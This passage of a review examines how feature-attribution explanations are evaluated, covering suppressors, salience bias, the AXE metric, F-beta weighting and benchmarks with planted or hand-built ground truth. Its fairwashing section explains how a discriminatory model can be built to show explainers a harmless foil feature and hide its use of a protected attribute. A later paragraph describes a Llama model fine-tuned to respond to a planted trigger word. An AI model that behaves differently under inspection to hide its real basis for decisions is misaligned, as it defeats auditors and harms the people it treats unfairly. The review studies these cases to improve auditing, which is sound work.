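where X₂ is independent of Y. The best model weights both features equally, and since X₁ + X₂ = Y, it recovers the label perfectly. X₂ cancels out and the output is statistically independent of it. Haufe and colleagues write that interventions on X₂ would not even affect the model's output, so it seems odd to say that the model bases its decision on X₂.

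But this is true only if X₁ changes along with X₂. Suppose Y is 1 and X₂ is 3, so X₁ is −2.

| What happens | X₁ | X₂ | Model output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| X₂ rises to 5 in the real world, so X₁ falls | −4 | 5 | 1 |
| Someone changes only the recorded value of X₂ to 5 | −2 | 5 | 3 |

The model's output doesn't change when the quantity X₂ changes in the world, but it does change when only the input value for X₂ changes. "Using a feature" is therefore ambiguous, as Haufe and colleagues say, but whether the model uses X₂ has a definite answer under each meaning. If the instrument that measures X₂ drifts by two units, every prediction will be off by two, and an engineer looking for the fault would want the explanation to include X₂.

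Elsewhere in the same paper, Haufe and colleagues come close to accepting this. They write that a developer who wants to remove unused inputs needs to know every feature the model uses, and that no single explanation can serve this developer, a regulator and a physician. Gjølbye and colleagues also want to explain the model itself, so they fit PatternLocal to the model's output because fitting it to the label "would explain the task, not the model".

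The disagreement is then mostly about what a heatmap is meant to show. Suppressors belong on a list of inputs that affect the output, but not on a list of features that carry information about the disease. One could also report both facts separately. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, note that combining a model of all the features with a statistical test of each one can distinguish informative features the model uses, informative features it ignores, suppressors, and features that are neither informative nor suppressors.

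### Heatmaps that follow neither standard

The argument that a heatmap is true to the model when it highlights a suppressor assumes that the heatmap depends on the model. In February 2026, Clark and colleagues reported an experiment that casts doubt on this assumption. They made three training sets from 9,600 photographs, half of cats and half of dogs. In one, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dog images and 20% of the cat images, so it was informative about the class. In another, it appeared on half of the images of each animal. The third had no watermarks.

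The networks trained with the informative watermark learned to rely on it. When the watermark was as informative in the test images as in training, they ranked a random dog image above a random cat image about 92% of the time (50% would be guessing). When it was equally common on cats and dogs, the figure fell to 79%. The networks trained with the uninformative watermark scored about 89% in both cases.

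Clark and colleagues then used five attribution methods to explain every network's predictions on the same test images, with and without the watermark. For each heatmap, they divided the average pixel importance in the watermark area by the average over the whole image. This ratio was around 2 when the watermark was present and around 1 when it was absent, regardless of how they had trained the network. The table shows two factors and how much of the variation in the ratio each explained.

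| Method | Whether the test image has a watermark (all networks) | Whether the watermark was informative in training (networks trained with watermarks) |
|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 45% | 2% |
| Integrated Gradients | 64% | 2% |
| Gradient SHAP | 63% | 2% |
| LRP-ε | 67% | 3% |
| LRP-αβ | 54% | 3% |

(The last two are variants of Layer-wise Relevance Propagation.)

The methods therefore barely distinguished networks that relied on the watermark as a clue from networks that did not. The watermark was always in the same place, so its absence was also a clue, as with the missing shape in LIN. A faithful heatmap for a network that relied on the watermark should also highlight that area when it is empty, but the ratio there was close to 1, so the methods seem to have missed this clue.

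Suppressors don't explain these results well. Networks trained with the uninformative watermark needed those pixels to cancel the watermark out and recognize the animal underneath. Yet explanations gave the watermark even more importance in networks trained without one. Clark and colleagues conclude that the methods mainly respond to salience, or how strongly something stands out in the image. To support this, they reversed the encoding so that dark pixels had high values. The images contained the same information, but the watermark now lowered the importance that Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε gave its area. In a second experiment, with 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles, four of the five methods gave more importance to lightness when an image was brighter, whether or not brightness had been informative in training.

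Some of the importance given to the watermark may still have been faithful. Networks trained without watermarks did slightly worse when half the images had one (87% instead of 90%), so the watermark did affect their output. Clark and colleagues also tested only convolutional networks and left the attribution methods at their default settings. But when a method highlights a feature that carries no information about the label, we can't assume that these networks used it.

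Salience could also distort benchmarks in the opposite direction. An explanation method may assign importance to planted features that stand out, such as artificial lesions in a brain scan, because they are bright. It would then get a good score for the wrong reason.

### Removing the correlations first

Suppressors are useful only because they are correlated with informative features, so one might try to remove the correlations before training. Clark and colleagues tried this in their February 2026 whitening study, using the 8 by 8 pixel version of XAI-TRIS, three types of model and sixteen attribution methods. Three of the five transformations worked well, but the other two, including partial regression, helped less. Partial regression replaces each feature with the part of it that the other features cannot predict.

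This is surprising because partial regression is the only one of the five that gives the suppressor a weight of zero in Example A. The weight is zero because partial regression replaces X₁ with X₁ − 1.01X₂, which is already the best combination of the two features, so the model doesn't need a second one. The suppressor is still there, but as part of the first feature, where a heatmap can't show it. With 64 pixels, each new feature mixes in all the others, and Clark and colleagues suggest that some of the signal may end up in the background.

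Sphering, one of the three more successful transformations, leaves weights of 0.93 and −0.36 in Example A. But its second feature is −0.32X₁ + 1.64X₂, which contains some of the label, so giving it importance no longer violates the association property. After whitening, a highlighted pixel therefore represents a mixture of original pixels. Higher scores show that importance has moved towards the shapes' positions on the grid, but the model may still be using the original background.

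### When no single pixel is informative

The association property applies to one feature at a time, which causes a difficulty in XOR, one of Clark and colleagues' own problems. In XOR, the four ways of adding or subtracting the two shapes are equally common.

| T | L | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Added | Added | 0 |
| Subtracted | Subtracted | 0 |
| Added | Subtracted | 1 |
| Subtracted | Added | 1 |

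The T is added in half of the images in each class. A pixel of the T therefore takes both signs equally often in both classes, so its value is independent of the label. The same is true of every pixel of the L. Under a strict reading of the property, no pixel may receive importance, so the only correct heatmap is blank.

In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark and colleagues mistakenly state that their ground truth for XOR matches the definition based on single-feature association. Elsewhere in the paper, they justify counting both shapes by accepting features associated with the label "by construction". That is sensible in a benchmark, where the makers know the construction, but it doesn't help anyone with real data.

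A suppressor is independent of the label on its own but becomes informative once another feature is known. The same is true of a pixel of the T, which becomes informative once a pixel of the L is known, so a test of single features would reject both. If the unknown genetic factors that scientists hope to discover were informative only in combination, the property would rule out highlighting any of them.

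Martin and Haufe concede the point under the heading "Univariate importance is insufficient". They illustrate it with a label that is the product of two random features. (As printed, with features that are 0 or 1, the example doesn't work, because each feature is associated with the product. It works with −1 and 1.)

Applying the rule to groups of features might fix this, though none of these papers proposes it. A feature could count as informative if it belongs to a group that is associated with the label and contains no smaller group associated with the label. In XOR without noise, a pixel of the T and a pixel of the L form such a group, so both count. In Example A, X₁ is already informative alone, so the pair X₁ and X₂ doesn't qualify, and the suppressor X₂ still doesn't count as informative.

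This still excludes some features that a scientist would want to know about. Suppose gene A has two equally common variants, and gene B is active in half of the patients. If B is active, one variant of A gives a 90% chance of a disease and the other a 10% chance. If B is inactive, the chance is 50% with either variant. Gene A is informative alone and B is not, so both the original rule and the repaired one would treat B like a suppressor, even though B determines whether A makes a difference to the chance of disease.

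Martin and Haufe solve this by using causal knowledge. Their cc-Shapley values measure what a feature adds when one sets the other features by intervention instead of observing them. In the breakfast example, setting a patient's glucose to 130 would reveal nothing about diabetes, however much they had eaten, so carbohydrates get zero importance. Gene B would get credit, because the genes help cause the disease and setting gene A leaves B's effect intact.

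The method requires a known causal graph, which researchers rarely have, and Martin and Haufe do not apply it to images. It also would not assign importance to the XOR pixels. In that benchmark the label determines the pixels, so setting the pixels of the L by intervention would break their link to the label. A pixel of the T would then be as uninformative as it is alone, and its cc-Shapley value would be zero.

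## When is a missed feature the worse error?

A bank uses a model to decide who gets a loan. The model relies on income and postcode, both of which are associated with repayment. An auditor wants to know whether it disadvantages an ethnic minority, which could happen through postcode if the minority lives mostly in certain areas. The explanations that the auditor receives give all the importance to income. They have an importance mass accuracy of 1, because income is a ground-truth feature, and they satisfy the statistical association property. But they leave out the one feature the auditor needed to see. (In this section, both kinds of error are relative to the used features unless the text says otherwise.)

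A false inclusion would do less damage here. If the explanations also highlighted the length of the loan, which the model ignores, the auditor could change it on some applications, run the model again and find that the output stayed the same. When the explanations omit a feature, the auditor has no reason to test it.

People who search for shortcuts have the same problem. Suppose the X-ray network relies on both the tissue and the hospital's timestamp, but a heatmap shows only the tissue. The heatmap's mass accuracy is 1 whether or not the benchmark counts the timestamp as ground truth. *AGOP-IxG* warns about explanations that sound plausible but are inaccurate, especially when people use them to contest decisions, audit fairness or meet disclosure requirements. Incomplete explanations are hard to catch in these settings because everything they highlight is correct.

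### Deliberate omissions

Some omissions are intentional. In "fairwashing", someone presents a discriminatory model with explanations that make it look fair. Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) recreated such an attack in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*. LIME and SHAP explain a prediction by running the model on artificial variations of the input. The attacker therefore builds a model that uses a protected attribute, such as race or sex, to decide about real people, but uses a harmless "foil" feature for the artificial variations. LIME or SHAP then highlights the foil and misses the protected attribute.

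Many tests of explanations also run the model on artificial inputs, so the same trick can fool them. Comparison with planted features is no help either, since real loan data have none. Rawal and colleagues propose three principles for a better metric:

- **Local contextualization:** the metric should not always favour the same explanation for different data points.
- **Model relativism:** it should not always favour the same explanation for different models.
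- **On-manifold evaluation:** the score should depend on how the model behaves on realistic data, not on artificial variations.

Planted answers violate the principle of model relativism. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle to Rashomon sets, which are groups of models that make similar predictions but may reach them in different ways. For example, an auditor might have to choose between two equally accurate credit models, only one of which uses postcode. A metric that compares both models' explanations with one ideal answer favours the same explanation for both, which hides the difference that matters to the auditor. LIN has this problem because its ground truth is the same for a network that relies on the T and a network that relies on the L.

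The paper's worked example is less convincing. It takes a linear model with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and treats the weights as the true explanation. Six common metrics depend only on the order or signs of the scores, so they would give the best scores to the same explanations if the weights were 0.99 and 0.01, even though the second feature would then hardly matter. But the true explanation does change with the model here, and a metric that compared the sizes of the weights would detect the change.

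### How AXE works

Rawal and colleagues propose a metric called AXE (for "ground-truth Agnostic eXplanation Evaluation"), which measures how well the highlighted features predict the model's output.

1. Take the explanation of one prediction and select the n features with the largest absolute scores.
2. Keep only those n columns of the dataset.
3. Find the k data points closest to the explained one in those columns.
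4. Use the model's outputs for these neighbours to guess its output for the explained point.
5. Repeat this for every data point, selecting the columns anew each time, and report how often the guess is right.

All the data points are real, so a model's behaviour on artificial inputs can't affect the score. To avoid choosing n, one can compute the score for every n and take the area under the resulting curve.

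In one example, a neural network predicts that a patient has diabetes, and four attribution methods explain the prediction differently. With four features and five neighbours, SHAP's explanation scores 1.0, Integrated Gradients' 0.8, LIME's 0.6 and plain gradients' 0.4. Each 0.2 gap presumably comes from a single neighbour, so this patient provides little evidence about which method is better in general.

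The main experiment used ten manipulated models trained on one lending dataset and two criminal-justice datasets. Rawal and colleagues constructed explanations by hand, each with a single most important feature, and checked whether a metric scored the protected attribute above the foils. They compared AXE with two metrics that change the input.

| Metric | Models for which the protected attribute scored above every foil |
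|---|---|
| AXE | 10 of 10 |
| Change in output when the important feature varies (higher is better) | 7 of 10 |
| Change in output when an unimportant feature varies (lower is better) | 3 of 10 |

Explanations that highlighted the protected attribute had AXE scores between 0.955 and 1.000, while those that highlighted a foil scored between 0.680 and 0.765. The foils may still have been uninformative, because if a model gives 70% of people the same answer, always guessing that answer is right 70% of the time.

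The pass mark also overstated the success of the first of the two rival metrics. In two of its seven successes, that metric scored explanations that highlighted some other feature, neither protected nor a foil, more than ten times as high as the correct ones. AXE ranked the correct explanations above these too for all ten models.

### Does AXE penalise omissions?

The experiment can't show when a missed feature is the worse error. On real data, each model used only one feature and the evaluation counted only one feature per explanation, so every wrong explanation both missed the used feature and falsely included another. No explanation was merely incomplete, as the ones the auditor received were.

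Suppose the bank's model approves only applicants who have a high income and live in a favoured postcode. Half of the applicants have a high income, half live in a favoured postcode, and the two are independent. The dataset also records the day of the month each person applied, which the model ignores. With plenty of data, the AXE scores are roughly as follows.

| Order of importance | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 |
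|---|---|---|---|
| Income, postcode, day | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Income, day, postcode | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 |

The model rejects everyone with a low income, so income alone predicts those decisions perfectly. It approves half of those with a high income, so income alone predicts those decisions no better than chance. Half the people are in each income group, so the accuracy from income alone is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Ranking postcode last lowers the score by 0.25 at n = 2 and has no effect at n = 1 or n = 3. The average score over the three values of n falls from 0.92 to 0.83.

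AXE therefore penalises an omission if the missing feature adds information about the model's output and n is large enough to include it. It penalises the omission less if another feature carries the same information. Suppose the model instead decides by postcode alone, and 90% of applicants have both a high income and a favoured postcode, or neither. An explanation that highlights only income then scores about 0.9. If the two features coincide for everyone, it scores 1, although the model does not use income.

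This leniency is reasonable for someone who only wants to predict the model's output. It is a serious weakness in an audit, where a harmless-looking feature may closely track the one that matters. Rawal and colleagues go too far when they write in the 2026 paper that AXE can determine when a model uses protected attributes. The only information AXE uses about the model is its outputs on the dataset. If two models have identical outputs there, every explanation gets the same AXE score for both, even if one model uses income and the other postcode. AXE therefore can't tell these models apart, although model relativism was meant to make that possible.

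In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) raise the more general concern that when a metric trains a new predictor, a flexible predictor can recover information that the explanation doesn't contain. This applies to AXE to some extent, because AXE takes only the choice of features from the explanation and learns from the data how they relate to the output. An explanation that wrongly presented a high income as a reason for rejection would get the same score as one that correctly presented it as a reason for approval.

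Selbæk and Hammer instead take each feature's effect from the explanations, add the effects up, and measure what share of the variation in the model's output the sum reproduces on new data. They fit only an overall level. Suppose a credit score is the sum of the effects of independent features, and postcode accounts for 20% of its variance. Explanations that miss postcode's effect but get every other effect right would score 0.8. Including a false effect of the same size for an unused, independent feature would also lower the score by 0.2, so in this simple case the metric penalizes both errors equally.

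### Putting a price on each error

Christen, Hand and Kirielle, in *A Review of the F-Measure*, stress that a performance measure should match the user's objectives. The F-beta score allows this by combining precision P and recall R with an adjustable weight:

F_β = (1 + β²) P R / (β² P + R).

A β above 1 gives omissions more weight than false inclusions, and a β below 1 does the opposite. According to *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to choosing metrics for image analysis, the most common choice is β = 1, which gives the F1 score.

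Suppose a model uses eight features. One explanation highlights four of them and nothing else, so its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.5. Another highlights all eight plus eight unused features, so its precision is 0.5 and its recall is 1.

| Explanation | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the used features, nothing else | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| All the used features and as many unused ones | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.83 |

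*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) used the same two cases to test metrics for another kind of explanation, short descriptions of what activates a single neuron. If a neuron responds to cats and dogs, "dog" is too narrow a description and "animal" is too broad. One test randomly removed half of the correct labels, and the other added as many random wrong labels as there were correct ones. For ideal neurons, precision never fell when labels were missing, and recall never fell when there were extra ones. Of the 18 metrics, five passed both tests, including the F1 score.

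Oikarinen and colleagues advise against relying solely on a metric that fails either test. Importance mass accuracy would fail an equivalent test for missing features by design. Their advice makes sense for neurons because they compare each description with the neuron's recorded activity, so a missing label means the description leaves out something the neuron responds to. But a planted feature missing from an explanation may be one that the model ignores.

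Applying F_β to a heatmap requires a rule for which pixels count as highlighted. The top-k rule from XAI-TRIS won't work because it makes precision and recall equal, so F_β is the same for every β. The rule must let the number of highlighted pixels vary, as a threshold does.

The weight has a direct interpretation as a cost. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) rewrites the score as

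1 − F_β = (β² × misses + false inclusions) / (β² × used features + highlighted features).

The numerator is the sum of the errors, with each miss weighted by β² and each false inclusion by 1. If a miss is four times as bad as a false inclusion, β should therefore be √4 = 2.

Two explanations with the same weighted error can get different scores, because the score's denominator grows with the number of highlighted features. At β = 2, an explanation that misses four of eight used features has a weighted error of 16, as does one that finds all eight but falsely includes sixteen others. The first scores 0.56 and the second 0.71.

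Even β = 1 doesn't treat the two errors equally. In the table above, the two explanations tie at β = 1, although one has four misses and the other has eight false inclusions. *Indirectly Supervised English Sentence Break Prediction Using Paragraph Break Probability Estimates* (2021) points out that F1 penalises misses more heavily and that no value of β always treats the two errors equally. The value needed depends on the number of errors, and with eight used features it is about 0.87 for two errors and 0.71 for four. Someone who knows how much each kind of error matters would do better to weight the errors accordingly and report the total.

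### Setting the weight for a purpose

Suppose an engineer debugging a model can test a highlighted feature in an hour, while a missed shortcut takes a hundred hours to repair. The ratio is 100, so β is 10. If the model uses 8 of 64 features, an explanation that highlights all 64 scores 0.94, and one that highlights only four of the used features scores 0.50. This ranking is correct, since 56 unnecessary tests take 56 hours and repairing four missed shortcuts takes 400. But the engineer could get the same result without an explanation by testing every feature, so a short list is useful only when tests take long enough to be worth avoiding.

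In scientific discovery, how much harm a false inclusion does depends on how hard it is to check. Subhash and colleagues describe a scientist studying a model of protein interactions who may prefer false positives to false negatives, because domain knowledge can weed out false positives, while false negatives leave possible discoveries hidden. Haufe and colleagues worry more about experiments wasted on uninformative features. These views are compatible. If a literature search can rule out a false lead in ten minutes, β should be well above 1, but if each lead requires a year in the laboratory, β may have to be below 1.

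An auditor usually needs a high β, since a missed feature may leave discrimination in place while a false one only leads to another test. That changes if a regulator penalizes banks based on the explanation alone, because it could then penalize a bank for something its model doesn't do. F-beta also gives every missed feature the same weight, whereas an auditor looking for discrimination cares far more about postcode than about the length of the loan. A weighted sum of the errors can account for this by giving each feature its own weight.

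For someone affected by a decision, false inclusions are often the worse error. Subhash and colleagues describe a patient who wants to lower their risk of heart disease and needs every change on the list to make a difference. This suggests a β below 1, but omissions can also make advice useless, as they did for the loan applicant with a low income and high debt. F-beta counts features one at a time, so it can't show whether a list includes enough of them to change the decision.

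### Recall of which features?

All these weights depend on measuring recall against the features the model used. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) defines recall this way for linear models, counting a feature as used if its weight in the model exceeds a threshold. The paper also derives the condition an attribution method must meet to maximise recall. This condition places no restriction on the scores of unused features, so a method that highlights every feature can have perfect recall.

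A neural network has no such list of weights to read off, and a benchmark with planted features may substitute the ground truth. Suppose a network for LIN relies only on the T. Relative to the ground truth, ignoring the blurred rims, a heatmap of the T alone has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, so

F_β = (1 + β²) / (1 + 2β²).

Against the ground-truth features, the T-only heatmap scores below 1 for every β above zero, while a heatmap of both shapes always scores 1. Lowering β shrinks this unfair penalty but never ranks the T-only heatmap first, even though it is the faithful one. At β = 0, the score is precision, and the two heatmaps tie. Against the features the model used, the T-only heatmap would score 1 at every β, and the heatmap of both shapes would score 0.56 at β = 0.5 and 0.83 at β = 2.

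## How can a benchmark establish which features a model used?

Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) trained convolutional networks to recognise shapes on textured backgrounds for *XAI-Units*, a benchmark for attribution methods. When every shape appeared equally often on every background, the attribution method DeepLIFT placed 94% of its importance on the shapes. When some shapes appeared mostly on certain backgrounds, that share fell to 52%, although these networks were no less accurate (93%, compared with 86% for the first networks). They had learned to rely on the backgrounds, so DeepLIFT presumably scored lower because it correctly gave the backgrounds importance, not because it had become worse.

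When the model was a vision transformer, a different type of network, only 71% of DeepLIFT's importance fell on the shapes, even on the balanced images. That network may have relied more on the background, or DeepLIFT may explain such networks poorly. Lee and colleagues call this uncertainty the "blame problem".

A low score can come from the model, the attribution method or the metric. The metric is the easiest to check, because researchers can test it on explanations they construct themselves, such as a heatmap of the T alone. To tell whether the problem is in the model or the attribution method, they need to know which features the model used.

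### Pitfalls in graph benchmarks

Researchers who work on graph neural networks met this problem early. Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021), in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, described several pitfalls of planting a motif in a graph and scoring explanations against it. The table follows the summary in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*

| Pitfall | What happens | Effect on scores |
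|---|---|---|
| Redundant evidence | Part of the motif is enough, so the network uses only that part | Too low for faithful explanations |
| Default answer | The network outputs one class unless it finds the other class's motif | Too low for faithful explanations |
| Weak network | The network never learned the planted rule | Too low for faithful explanations |
| Unsuitable architecture | The network has to process other parts of the graph | Too low for faithful explanations |
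| Trivial answer | A simple rule, such as highlighting a node's nearest neighbours, finds the motif | Too high for methods that ignore the network |

Agarwal and colleagues repeat the warnings about redundant evidence, weak networks and trivial answers. Trivial answers were a serious problem in the early synthetic datasets, where simple baselines such as PageRank, which scores nodes by how well connected they are, almost always beat the specialised explanation methods. Faber and colleagues built three new datasets to avoid the pitfalls, and none of the methods they tested did well on all three.

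An accuracy threshold identifies weak networks, and baselines reveal trivial answers. But even when a network is perfectly accurate, redundant evidence and default answers can make a benchmark wrong about which features the network used.

### Planting features that an accurate model needs

One remedy is to leave no redundancy in the data. If no model can reach the accuracy threshold without a certain planted feature, every model that passes must have used it. XOR meets this condition for the two shapes, because a model that ignores either one can't do better than chance.

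LIN on white noise could nearly meet this requirement with a stricter threshold. By the earlier estimate, a linear model that uses only one shape reaches about 81% accuracy, while the actual linear model reached 89.7%. A threshold of 85% would therefore exclude single-shape linear models. On the smoothed backgrounds, a single-shape model reaches about 99% and the actual model about 100%, so no practical threshold would exclude single-shape models.

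Numerical labels make the condition easier to meet. Suppose the label is the sum of five independent features with equal variance. A model that ignores one of them can explain at most 80% of the variation in the label, so a model that explains 99% must use all five.

Fontanesi and colleagues provide some evidence that this approach works. In three of their datasets, a network could classify every graph by its average number of links per node. In the fourth, HouseColors, the class depends on whether a graph contains a green or a blue house. The average number of links per node ranges from 2.03 to 2.35 in both classes, so it can't separate them. The table compares scores measured against the planted motifs, where 1 is perfect and about 0.5 is random.

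| Network | Attribution method | Datasets where counting links works | HouseColors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph Echo State Network | Integrated Gradients | 0.776 to 0.808 | 0.963 |
| Graph Echo State Network | CAM | 0.696 to 0.806 | 0.994 |
| Graph Isomorphism Network | Integrated Gradients | 0.834 to 1.0 | 0.994 |
| Graph Isomorphism Network | CAM | 0.903 to 0.954 | 0.990 |

A third method, GNNExplainer, scored only 0.517 on the Graph Isomorphism Network for HouseColors. The other two methods found the house almost perfectly for the same network, so the low score is almost certainly due to GNNExplainer itself.

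A benchmark's designers can easily leave a second way to predict the label by accident. In the synthetic data of Agarwal and colleagues, a node's label depends on how many motifs touch its immediate neighbourhood. Each motif changes the count, so one can't substitute for another. But every node also has numerical features, some of which are correlated with the label (four out of eleven in the standard dataset). A network could rely mostly on these features rather than the motifs. The ground truth also includes motif nodes up to three links away, although the label depends only on motifs that touch the immediate neighbours.

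Removing redundancy makes the data less realistic. Real datasets, such as the gene measurements in Bensmail's study, contain many features that can replace one another, and a benchmark without any reveals little about how attribution methods handle them. The guarantee also shows only that an accurate XOR model used something from each shape, and without noise a single pixel from each would be enough. It doesn't show whether the model also used features outside the ground truth.

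### Building the model by hand

Researchers can also set a network's weights by hand instead of training it. In *XAI-Units*, Lee and colleagues pair small synthetic datasets with hand-built networks that each show one type of behaviour. They derive the ground truth by setting features to a baseline value, usually zero, and recording how the output changes. With a baseline of zero, feature i in a weighted sum gets an importance of wᵢxᵢ.

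Their OR network needs a different rule because, when several features are true, any one of them is enough to make the output true. The program that flags a complaint if a message contains "broken" or "refund" works the same way. The network's inputs and outputs are 1 for true and −1 for false.

1. The message contains both words, so the input is (1, 1) and the output is 1.
2. Removing "broken" gives (−1, 1), and the output is still 1. The same happens with "refund", so removing one word at a time would give both words zero importance.
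3. Lee and colleagues instead switch both inputs to −1. The output falls from 1 to −1, a change of 2.
4. They divide this change equally between the two inputs that switched, so each word gets an importance of 1.

If the message contained only "broken", that word would get the full 2.

The AND network, which needs both words, has the same ground truth for the input (1, 1). These scores therefore have the same limitation as Shapley values, even though Lee and colleagues know exactly how both networks work.

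The result can also depend on the order in which features are set to the baseline. One of their networks gives a numerical feature a different weight depending on a yes-or-no feature. They suggest the example of a credit model in which salary matters more or less depending on whether the client is old or young. Suppose salary has a weight of 3 for old clients and 1 for young ones. For an old client with a salary of 2, the output is 6.

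| Procedure | Importance of salary | Importance of age |
|---|---|---|
| Set salary to zero first (*XAI-Units*) | 6 | 0 |
| Set age to "young" first | 2 | 4 |
| Average the two orders (Shapley values) | 4 | 2 |

The official ground truth gives age no importance, although being old triples the output. An explanation that correctly highlighted age would therefore score worse. This choice probably explains why a method that estimates Shapley values had an error of 0.073 on this network, while three gradient-based methods had no error.

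A hand-built model is still very useful for finding faults in a method, because errors can't be blamed on the model as they could be with a trained network. In another of the networks, some inputs add the same amount to the score of every class, so they can't affect the predicted probabilities. The version of DeepLIFT in Captum, a popular software library, gave these inputs high importance, with an average error of 62.9. Lee and colleagues found that the library applied a normalisation step in the wrong place, and correcting this reduced the error to zero.

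However, attribution methods may behave differently on trained networks. Lee and colleagues trained ordinary networks on the same data and scored the explanations against the same ground truth. The table gives the mean squared error, so lower is better. In the first task, some features cancel the effect of others.

| Method | Cancelling features, hand-built | Cancelling features, trained | OR, hand-built | OR, trained |
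|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value sampling | 0.055 | 0.068 | 0.010 | 0.034 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.175 | 0.060 | 0.000 | 0.034 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.175 | 0.061 | 0.000 | 0.033 |
| Input × Gradient | 0.175 | 0.108 | 3.287 | 0.066 |
| LIME (linear) | 0.179 | 0.253 | 0.064 | 0.063 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.470 | 0.574 | 0.352 | 0.180 |

Shapley value sampling is clearly best on the hand-built network with cancelling features, but does only about as well as Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT on the trained networks. Lee and colleagues suggest that cancellation in the hand-built network reduces some gradients to zero, which hides both features from gradient-based methods, whereas a trained network spreads the same behaviour over many neurons. Nobody knows whether the trained networks work like the hand-built ones, so a low score on them could again mean either that the explanation is wrong or that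 the model uses different features.

A compromise is to train a model whose structure makes its workings easy to read. Carmichael and Scheirer (2021), in *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers*, use models of the form

F(x) = f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + fₘ(x),

where each term depends on only some of the features. The terms can be neural networks, and their contributions to any prediction can be read off exactly. If one term takes income and another takes postcode and age, a researcher knows how much income contributed and how much postcode and age contributed together. The split between postcode and age remains unknown, so Carmichael and Scheirer compare explanations with the total for the pair. In their tests, SHAP did best overall, but all the methods began to fail as the number of features and interactions grew. Because the terms simply add up, none can serve as a backup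 for another, so these models avoid the difficulty of redundancy without testing how methods deal with it.

Lee and colleagues also trained a small Llama model to depend on a planted word, fine-tuning it to answer with a single fixed symbol whenever a prompt contained the trigger "Bumfuzzle". For a more aggressively trained version, a method that removes one word at a time assigned all the importance to the trigger. For a milder version, the method assigned the trigger only 8% of the importance, although the model still responded to it in every test. The stronger dependence made the explanation easy to check, but the model's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from about 50% to 8%.

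### Changing the input and recording the output

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues propose a framework that derives the ground truth from the behaviour of trained models. It builds on FunnyBirds, a 2023 dataset of computer-generated birds with six parts: beak, eye, feet, tail, wings and body. Each of its 50 classes has a particular combination of parts. The training images include birds with parts missing, so a later image of a bird without a tail is not entirely unlike those the network was trained on.

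The procedure for images has four steps.

1. Turn the birds into black-and-white silhouettes and drop three classes that differed from others only in colour, leaving 47.
2. Train a network to recognise the classes.
3. Remove one part at a time and run the network again.
4. Give every pixel of part j the importance gⱼ = f(x) − f(x without part j), where f is the network's output.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues make each time series by tracing a silhouette's outline and recording the distance from each point to the bird's centre. They still remove parts from the image, then convert the changed outline into a new series. For tables, they use three features with values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and lower one feature at a time by one step.

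They scored nine attribution methods, though not all on every type of data. The main metric adds up the overlap between the explanation and the ground truth, so a perfect match scores 1. It penalises omissions and false inclusions equally, but the ground truth is now the features the model used.

| Data | Model's F1 score | Best explanation score | Worst explanation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silhouettes | 0.89 | 0.380 (DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients) | 0.293 (LIME) |
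| Time series | 0.63 | 0.522 (RISE) | 0.007 (KernelSHAP) |
| Tables | 0.98 | 0.980 (plain gradients) | 0.560 (LIME) |

(RISE estimates importance by hiding random parts of the input.)

The time-series model is often wrong. This would be a serious problem if the planted features were the reference, but it matters less here because the ground truth describes what the model did. The silhouette results don't establish a clear ranking, because the two leading methods' scores had a standard deviation of about 0.43 across images, larger than their average scores. On a second metric, which measures how well an explanation separates important pixels from others, LIME came first with 0.932 and plain gradients scored 0.500, no better than chance. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues explain that LIME separated the bird from the background but did not identify the right parts.

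The ground truth also has weaknesses. It gives every pixel of a part the same importance, so if a network recognises wings by their tips, a heatmap that highlights only the tips is faithful but scores lower. This is the problem of subset explanations again, within a single part. For time series, removing a wing changes the length of the outline, which can shift all the later points. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues keep the centre fixed, but this doesn't correct the shift, so some of the recorded change may come from the shift.

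The near-perfect score of plain gradients on tables is partly built in. A gradient measures how the output responds to a tiny change in a feature, and the ground truth measures how it responds to a change of 0.01. Such small changes can miss a lot. In these data, the label is 1 if

0.5 sin(πx₁/2) + 0.25 sin(πx₂/2) + 0.125 sin(πx₃/2) > 0.6.

Suppose a network has learned this rule exactly and all three features are 1.

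| Change | Sum | Class |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.875 | 1 |
| x₁ falls to 0.99 | 0.875 | 1 |
| x₁ falls to 0 | 0.375 | 0 |
| x₂ falls to 0 | 0.625 | 1 |
| x₃ falls to 0 | 0.750 | 1 |
| x₂ and x₃ both fall to 0 | 0.500 | 0 |

Setting x₁ to zero changes the class, but lowering it by one step has almost no effect. Setting either x₂ or x₃ to zero makes no difference because each backs up the other, so their role appears only when both change. Faber and colleagues raised the same objection to removal tests on graphs, because a graph may contain two motifs that are each enough to determine its class.

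This could happen with the birds too. Only 50 of the many possible combinations of parts occur, so a network may be able to identify a bird from a few of its parts. With six parts, one could test all 64 combinations of present and missing parts for each image, but testing every combination of 4,096 separate pixels is impossible.

### Testing each planted feature on the trained model

Researchers could apply a similar test to every model trained on an existing benchmark and remove from that model's ground truth any planted feature it did not need. In LIN, for example, they could replace the patch at the T position with the patch at the same position in a randomly chosen image, and separately do the same for the L position. If a network relies on the T alone, the first swap reduces its accuracy from 100% to 50% (ignoring noise) and the second has no effect, so they would remove the L position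 from that network's ground truth. If a network weighs both positions equally and guesses when they conflict, either swap reduces its accuracy to 75%, so both positions would stay.

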